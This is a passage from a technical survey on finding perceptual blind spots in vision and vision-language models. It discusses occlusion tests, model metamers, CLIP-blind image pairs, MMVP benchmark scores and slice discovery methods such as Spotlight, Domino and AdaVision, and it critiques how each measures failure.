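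Half of POPE's questions ask about objects that aren't in the picture, so "no" stays correct however much of the picture is covered. A model that answered "no" whenever it didn't find the object would get all of those questions right. It could reach 80% accuracy overall by finding only 60% of the objects that were present ($0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.8$).

Lan and colleagues' tests on single objects avoid this problem, because they use only questions whose original answer is "yes". The researchers blacked out the object along its outline, blacked out a whole box around it, or had an image generator replace it with something unrelated. The table shows how often each model still said that the object was there:

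| Model | Original | Object blacked out | Box blacked out | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |
| InternVL3 8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |

The high scores in the second column are understandable, since a black shape with the outline of a baseball glove still looks like a glove. A black box hides the outline, but there may still be a glove behind it, and "yes" is a sensible guess on a baseball field. The last column is the most troubling, because LLaVA still reported a glove 63% of the time even though something else was visible in its place. Some of those answers could be right if the picture contained a second glove or the generator left traces of the first.

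Chandhok and colleagues measured how much an object's surroundings help a model name it. LLaVA-1.5 named 68.1% of objects in ordinary photographs, 42.1% when only the object's silhouette remained in its normal setting, and 21.4% when the silhouette stood on a white background. About half of the model's accuracy on silhouettes in their normal setting therefore depended on the surrounding scene.

### Why an unchanged answer need not mean blindness

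An answer can stay the same while the model becomes much less sure of it. Lan and colleagues measured this with the decision margin:

$$\Delta = \log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})$$

If the margin $\Delta$ falls from 4 to 1, the probability of "yes" drops from about 98% to 73%, counting only those two answers. The model still answers "yes", so accuracy doesn't reflect the change. In the tests, covering or replacing the object shrank the margin each time, but usually left it well above its level with no image at all. The models had used the object as evidence, along with other things in the picture.

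The evidence may also be redundant. If a photograph shows five chairs, covering one shouldn't change the answer to "Is there a chair?" The wording of other questions can reveal the answer. With no image, the models scored 50% to 57% on POPE, close to guessing, and 38% to 51% on A-OKVQA, a test of everyday knowledge about pictures. Lan and colleagues call both results near chance, but A-OKVQA normally offers four choices, so guessing would give 25%. If they kept that format, the models could answer many of the A-OKVQA questions from the words alone.

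Offering "unknown" as a third answer on POPE did not solve the problem. With no image, six of the seven models never chose it, and InternVL3 chose it 11% of the time. Qwen3-VL 32B chose it for 81% of very noisy images but never when the image was missing.

*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) reports that up to 97% of samples are insensitive to visual evidence. It compares how much altering an image changes the encoder's vectors with how much it changes the model's answer. In all six models tested, changes that appeared in the vectors often did not affect the answer. The paper also describes insensitivity as a property of the samples and of the usual way of training such models, not of any single model. But if altering an image leaves the answers of different models unchanged, the cause may be the image or the question. The answer may be easy to guess, for example, so a high percentage of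 unchanged answers can't be read as a percentage of blind spots.

A better test alters the image so that the correct answer changes. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) does this with classic visual illusions, such as two lines that look different in length but are equal. A model that has memorised the illusion will still answer "equal" after one line is lengthened. Many models kept their original answer when the edit had made it wrong. As a control, the test includes edits that don't change the correct answer, because a model that changes its answer after every edit isn't perceiving the image any better than one that never does.

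Even this test can't identify the faulty stage by itself. If the answer doesn't reflect the edit, the tester still has to check whether the encoder's output does.

### Finding a target without recognising it

Some newer systems search an image by cropping and enlarging parts of it before they answer. The crops record where the system looked, so a tester can tell whether it failed to find the target or failed to recognise it. *PixelEyes* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this purpose, Pinpoint-Bench. Its 433 questions about very large photographs give no hint of where to look. The average target covers 0.07% of the image. In a photograph of 5,500 by 3,516 pixels, that is about 116 by 116 pixels, which would shrink to 7 by 7 if the model received the photograph at a width of 336 pixels.

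People marked the exact outline of each target. The localization success rate is the share of questions on which at least one of the system's crops covered the target. Gong and colleagues subtract accuracy from this rate and call the difference "inattentional blindness". The term refers to cases in which a crop covered the target but the system still gave the wrong answer.

The subtraction can hide some of these cases. A system may also answer correctly without ever cropping the target, by guessing or by seeing enough in the full image. The difference is therefore

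$$\text{localization} - \text{accuracy} = \text{(found, wrong)} - \text{(not found, right)}$$

If a system finds the target but answers wrongly on 20% of questions, and guesses right without finding it on 15%, the reported gap between finding the target and answering correctly is only 5 points. Directly counting the questions where the system found the target but answered wrongly would avoid this understatement. A crop can also include the target but be too wide to make it legible, which means the system didn't zoom in far enough. The tester should therefore record how many pixels the target had in the crop.

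In Gong and colleagues' system, PixelEyes, a vision-language model decides what to look for and proposes a region, and a separate segmentation model tries to outline the target there. If the segmentation model finds nothing, the system moves to a new region instead of cropping the same one more tightly. They report that PixelEyes outperforms earlier search systems of the same size and takes fewer steps. They also trained the vision-language model on 5,800 example searches, so this training may account for some of the improvement.

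In psychology, inattentional blindness means failing to notice something unexpected while concentrating on another task. A system that crops its target is looking for it, so it fits this definition only loosely. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) comes closer to the original experiments. The study added a translucent disc or a yellow star to 12 medical images of the chest and asked each of four models either to count the pairs of ribs or to describe everything in the image, including anything unexpected.

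When the task was counting, two OpenAI models never mentioned the disc, and a Claude Sonnet model mentioned it 70% of the time. When the instruction was to describe everything, the four models reported it in 67% to 96% of cases. (Two of the images turned out to be duplicates and two weren't X-rays, but leaving them out didn't change the direction of the results.)

The models could evidently detect the disc in most of these images, so a blind spot in the encoder doesn't explain why they didn't mention it while counting. The omission may not have been a failure, since the prompts asked only about ribs. A tester who suspects that a model can't see something should therefore ask about it directly before looking for a fault in the model's vision.

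## Searches for different images that a model treats as the same

A search looks for two images that people can easily tell apart but for which the model produces almost the same output or internal vectors. Unlike the tests described so far, it does not require a guess about what the model might miss, such as a faint pattern or an object near the edge.

Some insensitivity is desirable, since a model that labels dogs should give the same answer when the light changes. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) call insensitivity excessive when it extends to changes that matter for the task. On handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs, they could alter the class-specific content of almost any image without changing the network's hidden activations. They attribute this partly to cross-entropy, the usual training objective, which rewards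 a network for predicting the right label. If a few features are enough to do that, training offers little further reward for registering the rest.

Szegedy and colleagues described the reverse case, adversarial examples, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), under the heading "Blind Spots in Neural Networks". They found these imperceptibly altered images by optimisation and argued that random sampling around a photograph would rarely find one. The network disagrees with people in both cases, but it fails to register visible content only when it is excessively invariant.

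### Why so many changes leave the output alone

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, which an ImageNet classifier turns into 1,000 class scores. A small change $v$ to the image changes the scores by approximately $Jv$, where $J$ is a matrix with 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns. Each row rules out at most one independent direction, which leaves at least 149,528 independent directions in which a small step changes no score to first order. As the step gets smaller, any change in the scores shrinks much faster than the step.

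Most of these directions are harmless. A typical one looks like faint static, and others alter things that a classifier should ignore, such as the shade of the wall behind a dog. Even a perfect classifier with 1,000 smooth outputs would have as many, so their number is not evidence of blind spots. The directions matter if many small steps along them can add up to a change that people would notice and that should have altered the classifier's answer.

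Balasubramanian and colleagues give a reason to expect long, straight paths of this kind. Many networks are piecewise linear, so the gradient of a class score is constant within each of many small regions of image space. To keep the score constant, a straight path that crosses $n$ regions must be perpendicular to $n$ gradients, which typically leaves about 150,528 − $n$ directions. A path could cross thousands of regions and still have many possible directions. But this argument doesn't show whether the path leads to more static or to a picture of something else.

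### Following a level set from a goose to a terrier

Balasubramanian and colleagues developed level set traversal, the method that gradually changed an image of a goose into one of a Scottish terrier. A level set contains all the images for which a model has the same confidence in one class. The search starts at a source image and moves towards a target image in steps meant to stay on the source's level set.

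At each step, it computes the difference $\Delta x$ between the target and the current image $x$, and the gradient $g$ of the model's loss for the source class. Moving along $g$ would change the confidence fastest, so the search subtracts that part of the difference:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \eta\left(\Delta x - \frac{g \cdot \Delta x}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\,g\right) + x_{\parallel}$$

The factor $\eta$ sets the step length. Because level sets curve, even a perpendicular step can reduce the confidence somewhat, so the small correction $x_{\parallel}$ moves against the gradient to restore it. The search stops if the confidence falls too far below that of the source.

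In a simple example, an image has two pixels and the loss depends only on their sum, so $g = (1, 1)$. The source is (0.5, 0.5) and the target is (0.9, 0.7), a difference of (0.4, 0.2). The part of this difference along the gradient is (0.3, 0.3), and removing it leaves (0.1, −0.1). With $\eta = 1$ and no correction, the new image is (0.6, 0.4). It has the same sum as the source, so the confidence is unchanged, but the distance to the target falls only from 0.45 to 0.42.

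In a two-pixel image, the search can move along only one line. In a full-sized image, it can move in 150,527 independent directions while holding a single class score constant. If the difference between source and target were spread evenly over all directions, the part along the gradient would be about 1/388 of its length, and the search could get almost all the way to the target.

Balasubramanian and colleagues ran the search on about 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with five targets from other classes. They tested ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, DeiT-S, along with versions of both that had undergone adversarial training, meaning they were trained on correctly labelled adversarial examples. They also measured confidence on blends of the source and final images, either along a straight line from the source to one final image or across a triangle with the source and two final images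 at its corners.

| Network | Typical pixel difference between final image and target | Confidence on source | Average along lines | Average across triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.008 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.029 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S | 0.011 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.046 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

The pixel difference is a root mean square on a scale from 0 to 1. For the standard ResNet-50, the final image differed from the target photograph by about 2 brightness levels out of 255. The model's confidence stayed high along the lines but was much lower across the triangles. Balasubramanian and colleagues compare the region of high confidence to a star whose narrow arms reach towards images of other classes.

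Because the pixel difference is small, the final image is also an adversarial example. It is a photograph of a terrier with an almost invisible change, and the network labels it a goose. Balasubramanian and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance but point to a difference in the network's confidence along the path between two images. When they blended an ordinary photograph with a standard adversarial example that the network assigned to the same class, the median confidence dropped almost to zero along the way. It stayed close to 1 between the source and final images of their own search.

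The search revealed a real property of the network's geometry, but the network normally recognises the terrier and calls it a goose only after the search has adjusted the pixels. ResNet-50 gave ordinary source photographs an average confidence of 0.99 in their own class, and its confidence in "goose" collapsed when the line was continued even slightly beyond the final image.

### When protection against small changes goes too far

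In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen (2019) found that adversarial training can make excessive invariance worse. This training requires the network to give the same label to every image within a set distance of a training image. If people would put some of those images in a different class, the network learns to ignore a change that matters.

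Balasubramanian and colleagues cite a network that classifies handwritten digits, with a mathematical guarantee of 87% accuracy under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. Other researchers altered the digits within that limit until people read them differently, and the network's agreement with people fell to 60%. The guarantee still held because it only covered the original labels.

The evidence from photographs is less consistent. In ResNet-50, adversarial training raised the share of triangle blends within 0.1 of the source's confidence from 51% to 79%, and Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that it increases under-sensitivity. But in DeiT-S the share fell from 67% to 43%. The final images for both adversarially trained networks were also further from their targets, and some contained visible traces of the source. By this measure, even ResNet-50 became less under-sensitive.

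### Model metamers

Two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical to a person because they excite the eye's receptors equally. Vision scientists call such pairs metamers. *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* applied the idea to neural networks. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) extended it to many more models.

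To make a model metamer, Feather and colleagues chose a photograph and one stage of a network and recorded the activations $A$ at that stage. They then took an image of random noise and adjusted its pixels over 24,000 steps to bring its own activations $A'$ as close as possible to the photograph's, by minimising

$$\frac{\lVert A - A' \rVert}{\lVert A \rVert}$$

This procedure does not push the image to look either like or unlike the photograph. If the activations match at one stage of a feedforward network, they also match at every later stage, because the later stages receive only that stage's output. Feather and colleagues kept an image only if its activations matched the photograph's far more closely than the activations of random pairs of photographs match each other, and if the network gave it the same label as the photograph.

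They made metamers of 400 photographs in 16 categories and asked people to choose the category. Each image appeared for 300 milliseconds. Guessing would give 6.25% accuracy, while people in an earlier laboratory version of the test identified 88.8% of natural photographs. Results for ten standard networks followed the same course:

| Stage that the metamer matches | What people saw | How well people recognised it |
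|---|---|---|
| Early | An image much like the original | Fully |
| Intermediate | An increasingly distorted image | Less well with each stage |
| Last | Often something like noise | Near the guessing rate |

The networks recognised their own metamers from every stage as well as they recognised the photographs. This shows that their late stages preserve very little of what people need to identify an object.

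Yet a late-stage metamer is a poor example of a blind spot. If a network labels an image an elephant when it looks like static to people, the error would count in perimetry as a false positive rather than a miss. The terrier labelled as a goose is closer to a miss, because people can plainly see the terrier.

Feather and colleagues changed how the networks were trained to find out why late-stage metamers were unrecognisable to people. Metamers from networks trained without labels, or trained to rely less on texture, were equally unrecognisable. Adversarial training made them more recognisable, but training with random noise of the same strength did not. In every network tested, people still recognised late-stage metamers less well than natural photographs.

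Reducing aliasing also made metamers easier for people to recognise, mostly those from the intermediate stages. Feather and colleagues compared a network with less aliasing to one whose first stage imitates the visual cortex. The two resisted adversarial examples about equally well, but people recognised the less-aliased network's metamers much more often. A tester therefore can't assume that a network resistant to small changes will detect large ones.

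Much of the invariance is specific to each network. Other networks usually failed to recognise a standard ResNet-50's late metamers, and across 219 stages of different visual models, how often people recognised the metamers closely tracked how often other networks did. Feather and colleagues suggest using other networks' recognition to screen new models without recruiting people each time. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports the same explanation. Its metamers became recognisable even at late stages when they had to match several convolutional networks at once, presumably because the networks did not share the same quirks. Ensembles of standard vision transformers did not produce the same improvement.

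### CLIP-blind pairs

A search can also look through existing images instead of making new ones. In *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), Tong and colleagues searched ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of web pictures, for pairs that CLIP treated as nearly the same. To find which of those pairs looked different, they used DINOv2, an encoder that learned from images without captions. They called a pair "CLIP-blind" if its cosine similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2.

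The method depends on DINOv2 encoding details that CLIP misses. *Eyes Wide Shut?* cites earlier evidence that it does, and *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) also found that images rebuilt from DINOv2 features resembled the originals more closely than images rebuilt from CLIP features. The search will still miss any difference that neither model encodes. A reference encoder closer to human judgement might catch more, and *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that fine-tuning for robustness moves both CLIP and DINO in that direction.

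"Blind" is also too strong a word for a similarity of 0.95. Two vectors of length 1 with that similarity are about 18° apart, and the distance between their tips is about 0.32. That gap may be enough for a trained probe to tell the pictures apart. Many vision-language models also receive CLIP's patch tokens instead of the single vector used in the search, and those tokens may preserve the difference. A CLIP-blind pair is a good candidate for a blind spot, but confirming it requires testing the complete model on that pair.

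### From pairs to questions

Tong and colleagues turned 150 image pairs into a test called MMVP, for Multimodal Visual Patterns. They inspected each pair by hand and wrote a question about the difference, such as whether a dog faces left or right. A model sees one picture at a time and gets credit only if it answers correctly for both.

This scoring is well suited to finding blind spots. A model that guesses at random gets both answers right in 25% of pairs. A model that can't tell the two pictures apart and always gives the same answer is right about half of the individual questions but gets no pairs right. In 2024, the open models LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 all scored below 25%, so they were probably repeating answers instead of guessing. GPT-4V did better but was still more than 50 points behind people, who answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. (People's score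 on pairs would be somewhat lower, perhaps 92% if their mistakes were independent.)

Tong and colleagues sorted the differences into nine patterns, including orientation, counting, viewpoint and colour, and tested ten CLIP-type models on 15 pairs for each. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 got 19.3% of pairs right with images 224 pixels wide and 20.0% with images 336 pixels wide. SigLIP scored 37.8% at 224 pixels and 37.0% at 384. An EVA-02 model with 5 billion parameters scored only 33.3%. Tong and colleagues conclude that larger models and more training data help with only two of the nine patterns, colour and the state of an object.

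That conclusion rests on few pairs, since one extra correct pair moves a pattern's score by 6.7 points. The comparison between models is also uneven, because Tong and colleagues chose the original pairs that OpenAI's ViT-L/14 confused, so that model was bound to do badly. They didn't choose pairs that SigLIP confused, which may partly explain its higher score.

LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP also tended to fail on the same patterns as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7 across the nine patterns. Replacing some of LLaVA's CLIP features with DINOv2 features raised its MMVP score, up to a share of about 75%, but made it worse at following instructions. Alternating tokens from the two encoders avoided that loss. The improvement suggests that the encoder was part of the problem, but DINOv2 had an unfair advantage on this test because it could already tell apart the images in every original pair.

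### MMVP scores on newer models

Basappa, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *AMVICC*, repeated the test on 11 models, most of them released in 2025. They report accuracy on single questions and on pairs in each of the nine categories. Those figures reveal how many pairs had one right answer and how many had none:

| Model | Single questions right | Pairs with both right | One right | Neither right |
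|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B | 92.3% | 128 | 21 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.7% | 116 | 31 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 85.0% | 107 | 41 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0% | 105 | 42 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 83.7% | 104 | 43 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.3% | 86 | 60 | 4 |
| Grok 4 | 64.0% | 66 | 60 | 24 |

Most models have improved greatly since 2024, but their remaining failures still look like invariance. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 45 pairs, and in 42 of them it answered exactly one of the two questions correctly. Since there were two opposite answers to choose from, it presumably gave the same answer for both pictures. Claude Sonnet 4 did this on eight of the nine pairs about viewpoint. Its score of 55.6% on those individual questions is slightly above chance, but it distinguished the pictures in only one pair.

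Grok 4 got both answers wrong in 8 of 15 orientation pairs, but these failures are poor evidence of a blind spot. It may have answered "left" for a dog facing right and "right" for a dog facing left, which would mean it distinguished the images but mislabeled them. It may also have given answers that GPT-4, which graded the test, couldn't match to either option.

Llama 3.2, from 2024, ranked above every newer model, although its lead over Llama 4 Maverick could be due to chance. The questions had been public since January 2024, so some models may have trained on them. Basappa and colleagues can't tell from their scores whether a model saw the answer in the image or remembered it from training.

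Wizwand's *vision understanding*, an online leaderboard, lists GPT-5 at 86.33%. This must be accuracy on single questions, because 259 correct answers out of 300 gives that percentage and no whole number of pairs out of 150 does. The pair score could be anywhere from 109 to 129 pairs, or 73% to 86%, depending on how the 41 mistakes were spread across the pairs.

No comparable MMVP results seem to exist for the frontier models of 2026. Several of those models still failed many of the students' questions in Santelmo and colleagues' test, but those questions weren't chosen by comparing encoders, so the results can't show whether newer models still confuse CLIP-blind pairs.

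### Which failures occur in ordinary photographs

CLIP-blind pairs are the most useful of the three kinds of match for a tester who wants to know what a model will miss in use, because they are the only ones that consist of real photographs. A camera will almost never produce a late-stage metamer or the exact pixel pattern at the end of a level set traversal.

But these searches can't show how often the failure will happen. A million photographs form about 500 billion pairs, so a search can find thousands that the model confuses even if such pairs are extremely rare. Tong and colleagues then selected 150 pairs by hand, so the failure rate on them, like the rate on the students' questions, doesn't apply to ordinary photographs.

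The two photographs in a pair may also differ in several ways, which makes it hard to tell which difference the model failed to detect. A tester can isolate one difference by editing a single photograph. If a model confuses pictures of dogs facing left and right, for example, the tester can mirror new photographs of dogs that no search selected for being difficult. Mirroring reverses the direction but keeps the dog's size and sharpness the same. The tester can then measure how often the model gives the same answer to both versions.

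## Error analysis on image collections: finding groups of images that fail

A tester can run the model on a large set of labelled images and study its mistakes without needing a theory about what the model might miss. The difficulty is finding mistakes that have something in common, because isolated errors don't point to a blind spot.

The overall error rate is little help in finding groups of images that fail. Suppose a detector makes 500 errors on 10,000 images, a rate of 5%. If 200 of the images show streets at dusk and the detector fails on 30% of them, they account for only 60 of the errors. The other 440 errors are spread over 9,800 images, so the error rate without the dusk scenes is still 4.5%. A new version that failed on half of the dusk scenes but only 3.5% of the other images would have a lower overall error rate, 4.4%, despite doing worse at dusk.

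If the collection records the time of day, the tester can calculate the error rate at dusk directly. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises developers to do this for every relevant subset, such as patient groups and types of scanner. But many collections lack such labels, and nobody can list every condition in advance. Slice discovery methods look for groups with high error rates without using such labels.

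### From scattered errors to a tested description

Slice discovery usually has four steps:

1. **Embed the images.** A network turns each image into a vector, so that images with similar content tend to lie close together.
2. **Cluster them by content and error.** Clustering by content alone might put all the street scenes together, and collecting the errors alone gives a heap of unrelated pictures. The algorithm looks for similar images on which the model often fails.
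3. **Describe each cluster.** A person or another model looks for what the images share, such as "street lamps at dusk".
4. **Test the description on new images.** The tester collects other images that fit the description, without regard to whether the model gets them right, and measures the error rate.

The last step is necessary because the algorithm selects for errors. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, give the example of a model that correctly classifies 90% of images of zebras with people. If an algorithm returned only the other 10%, the tester would conclude that the model always fails on zebras with people.

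### Spotlight, Domino and PlaneSpot

The first two steps vary considerably across three algorithms: Spotlight (d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues, 2021), Domino (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), and PlaneSpot (Plumb and colleagues).

| | Spotlight | Domino | PlaneSpot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the vectors | The tested model's last hidden layer | CLIP | The tested model's last hidden layer |
| Reduction before clustering | None | To 128 numbers | To 2 numbers |
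| Information about errors | Size of the loss | True and predicted labels | Confidence in the right class |
| Grouping | One region at a time | Several clusters at once | Several clusters at once |
| Description | By a person | Automatic | By a person |

Spotlight looks for a region of the vector space where the average loss is high. (The loss is large when the model is confidently wrong.) It gives each image $i$, with vector $x_i$, a weight that falls with distance from a centre $\mu$:

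$$k_i = \max(1 - \tau \lVert x_i - \mu \rVert^2,\ 0)$$

A larger $\tau$ makes the region smaller. The algorithm adjusts $\mu$ and $\tau$ to maximise the weighted average of the losses $\ell_i$, while keeping the total weight above a minimum $S$:

$$\max_{\mu,\tau} \frac{\sum_i k_i \ell_i}{\sum_i k_i} \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i k_i \geq S$$

Without the minimum, the region could shrink to the single image with the highest loss. d'Eon and colleagues set $S$ to 2% of the collection for image models, because they saw no common theme in much smaller regions and too much variety in larger ones. To find another region, the algorithm reduces the losses of the images it has already covered and searches again.

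The researchers tested Spotlight on a network that predicts the perceived gender of faces. The first five regions it found contained mostly faces in profile, young children, shadowed or partly hidden faces, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. Spotlight found these regions without labels for pose, lighting, age or race. The images with the highest loss, by contrast, were a mixture of blurred, dark and badly framed faces.

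Domino assumes that each image belongs to one of several hidden groups. Each group has its own bell-shaped spread of vectors and its own mix of true labels and predictions. An image with vector $z$, true label $y$ and prediction $\hat{y}$ fits group $j$ in proportion to

$$P(j)\,P(z \mid j)\,\left[P(y \mid j)\,P(\hat{y} \mid j)\right]^{\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0$, Domino would group images by content alone. A larger $\gamma$ separates, for example, birds that the model missed from birds that it detected, even if the pictures look alike. Because the vectors come from CLIP, Domino needs the tested model's answers but not its internal values, so it also works on commercial models.

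PlaneSpot examines one class at a time. It compresses the model's own vector for each image to two numbers and adds the model's confidence in the right class as a third. The compression helps because clustering is usually easier in fewer dimensions. PlaneSpot then fits bell-shaped clusters and ranks them by error rate multiplied by number of errors. The dusk scenes would score 0.3 × 60 = 18, while a group of 20 images with 10 errors would score 0.5 × 10 = 5.

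### Planting blind spots to test the methods

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's weaknesses, so it is hard to tell what a slice discovery method has missed. Plumb and colleagues therefore built SpotCheck, which plants known weaknesses in small networks. (They call any weak slice a "blindspot", whatever its cause.)

SpotCheck generates pictures of simple shapes that vary in size, colour and texture, and networks learn to report whether a picture contains a square. To create a weakness, the researchers mislabel every training image that has a chosen combination of features, such as a square together with a circle. The networks were about 99% accurate on images without a mislabelled combination and almost always wrong on images with one.

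They tested 100 such networks with one to three weaknesses each, and let every method return ten groups. A planted weakness counted as found if at least 80% of its images fell in groups where at least 80% of the images had that weakness. They repeated the test on photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, with planted weaknesses such as "elephants with people", and lowered both thresholds to 50%. The comparison includes Barlow, an earlier method that uses decision trees.

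| Method | Planted weaknesses found, synthetic images | Returned groups that matched none, synthetic images | Planted weaknesses found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

Even with the easier standard, the best method missed about half of the weaknesses in photographs. All the methods did worse when a network had several weaknesses, often because they merged two into one group. The low rates of false groups also make the methods look better than they are. The networks used to measure these rates made almost no errors outside the planted groups, so a method that looked for errors would rarely report a false group. Plumb and colleagues couldn't measure false groups on photographs because those networks also had unknown weaknesses.

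Every method was worse at finding weaknesses that depended on whether the square lay above or below the centre line. This is a serious drawback when looking for the equivalent of a scotoma. Moving one object across the image is a much more direct test.

Eyuboglu and colleagues built a larger benchmark from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, with 1,235 combinations of a dataset, a model and a known weak slice. The slices were rare in training, lacked a feature that usually accompanied the class, or had more wrong labels than the rest of the data. Domino found 36% of the slices, and earlier methods found at most 23%. For slices that lacked the usual feature, however, simply sorting photographs by true and predicted label worked better than Domino's clustering.

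The two benchmarks differ in which vectors worked best. On SpotCheck's synthetic images, the two methods that used the tested network's own vectors did best. In Domino's benchmark, CLIP's vectors worked much better than those of the trained photograph classifiers. Plumb and colleagues found that Domino's advantage over Spotlight on COCO came partly from CLIP, and they suggest that CLIP suits photographs because it was trained on similar pictures.

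Neither benchmark shows how well the methods find failures of perception. A network that has learned to answer "no square" whenever a square appears with a circle has to register both shapes, so its vectors can contain the features that define the weakness. If a network fails to register something, its vectors may not separate images that contain it from images that don't. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) raises the similar objection that training teaches networks to ignore variations that don't matter for the task. If such a variation causes errors, clustering the network's own vectors may miss it.

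CLIP's vectors provide a second check, but CLIP also has blind spots, as the CLIP-blind pairs show, so it would be sensible to run the same search with several encoders and compare the groups.

### What people conclude from a cluster

Even a well-chosen group of images is of little use if people misunderstand what the images have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this with 15 computer science students in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on COCO and ran Domino and PlaneSpot on its results for five kinds of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. As a baseline, they made groups of randomly chosen errors.

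Each student saw 20 images from each of 12 groups and described where they thought the model did badly. The researchers then used CLIP to find images that fitted each description, checked them by hand, and measured the model's accuracy on up to 40 of them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was more than 20 percentage points below the model's overall accuracy on that kind of object.

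Among the 136 descriptions with at least 15 matching images, 73% of Domino's were correct, compared with 49% of PlaneSpot's and 35% of those for the random errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. Some descriptions must also have been misjudged, because 15 images is a very small sample. At 60% accuracy, the standard error would be about 13 points, so a true gap of 10 points could easily be measured as 20.

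Johnson and colleagues also found that students' descriptions were no more likely to be correct when they fitted most of the images in a group. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all Domino and PlaneSpot groups.

The students also often disagreed with each other. Three of them described each group, and all three gave the same description, such as broccoli on pizza, for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot groups. For 30% of the groups, all three descriptions were different. A team could make use of such disagreement by testing every description its members propose.

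### Using other models to name the groups

Domino names its groups automatically. It averages the CLIP vectors of the images in a group, subtracts the average for the whole class, and picks the phrase whose CLIP vector best matches the remainder. Without the subtraction, the best phrase for a group of missed birds would probably be "bird". In tests on photographs, the correct name ranked first among thousands of phrases for 35% to 41% of groups, depending on why the model did poorly on them, and in the top ten for 49% to 57%.

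Domino's descriptions were less useful on strong classifiers. In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) ran two versions of Domino on ImageNet classifiers. Of the descriptions, 61.6% from one version and 33.3% from the other were nonsensical or left out the object in question. One was "a photo of setup by banana". Other descriptions made sense but missed the cause of the failures. For example, one described a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom, but the classifier failed on only 10% of new images that fit this description.

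Several newer methods give language models or vision-language models a larger role. *GH-ESD* (2025) reverses the usual order for object detection and segmentation by having a language model first propose conditions under which detection might fail, especially relations between objects. A vision-language model then finds objects that meet each condition, and the method tests statistically whether errors increase with the condition. It can find only weaknesses that the language model proposes. The paper also provides a benchmark of slices that experts defined from real detection and segmentation failures.

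*VISLIX* (2025) lets a person direct the search through a detector's errors by asking questions in ordinary language. For medical images, *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) uses written reports and patient records as well as the images. It compares error rates between images with and without a certain attribute that share the same true label. This is useful because the model may otherwise seem weak on a slice only because the slice contains more cases of a difficult disease.

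*CB-SLICE* (2026) objects that the models that name the slices are unconnected to the reasoning of the model under test, so a description can fit the images perfectly and still have nothing to do with why the model failed. The paper instead finds slices inside a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that first scores concepts people can understand and then bases its answer on those scores. The explanation therefore comes from the scores that determined the answer, but the method doesn't apply to most existing models, which have no concept-scoring stage.

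### Searching for new images with AdaVision

Gao and colleagues built AdaVision to search for groups of images that a model fails on while testing it on new images. The tester types a description, such as "stop sign", and CLIP retrieves matching pictures from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion web images. The tester marks some of the model's answers as right or wrong. AdaVision then combines the vectors of the failed images with the vector of the description and searches again, so each round moves closer to the images the model gets wrong. GPT-3, a language model, suggests further descriptions to try.

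Forty people used the tool for 15 to 20 minutes, and also used a version that didn't adapt to their answers. They found almost twice as many failures with the full version. For example, they found that Google's commercial object detector missed stop signs and bicycles partly covered by snow, and that an ImageNet classifier tended to label pictures of kitchen worktops as microwaves.

To compare AdaVision with Domino, the researchers collected 50 new images for each description and measured how often two classifiers failed:

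| Source of the descriptions | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Class name only ("a photo of a banana") | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, two versions | 7.3% and 8.6% | 20.4% and 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

Gao and colleagues describe Domino's failure rates as close to the baseline. That is fair for ResNet-50, but for ViT-H/14 the failure rates are about six times the rate for the class name alone. They based their judgement partly on the 11.5% error rate on ImageNet's own test images, which isn't comparable because ImageNet accepts only one label even when a picture shows several objects.

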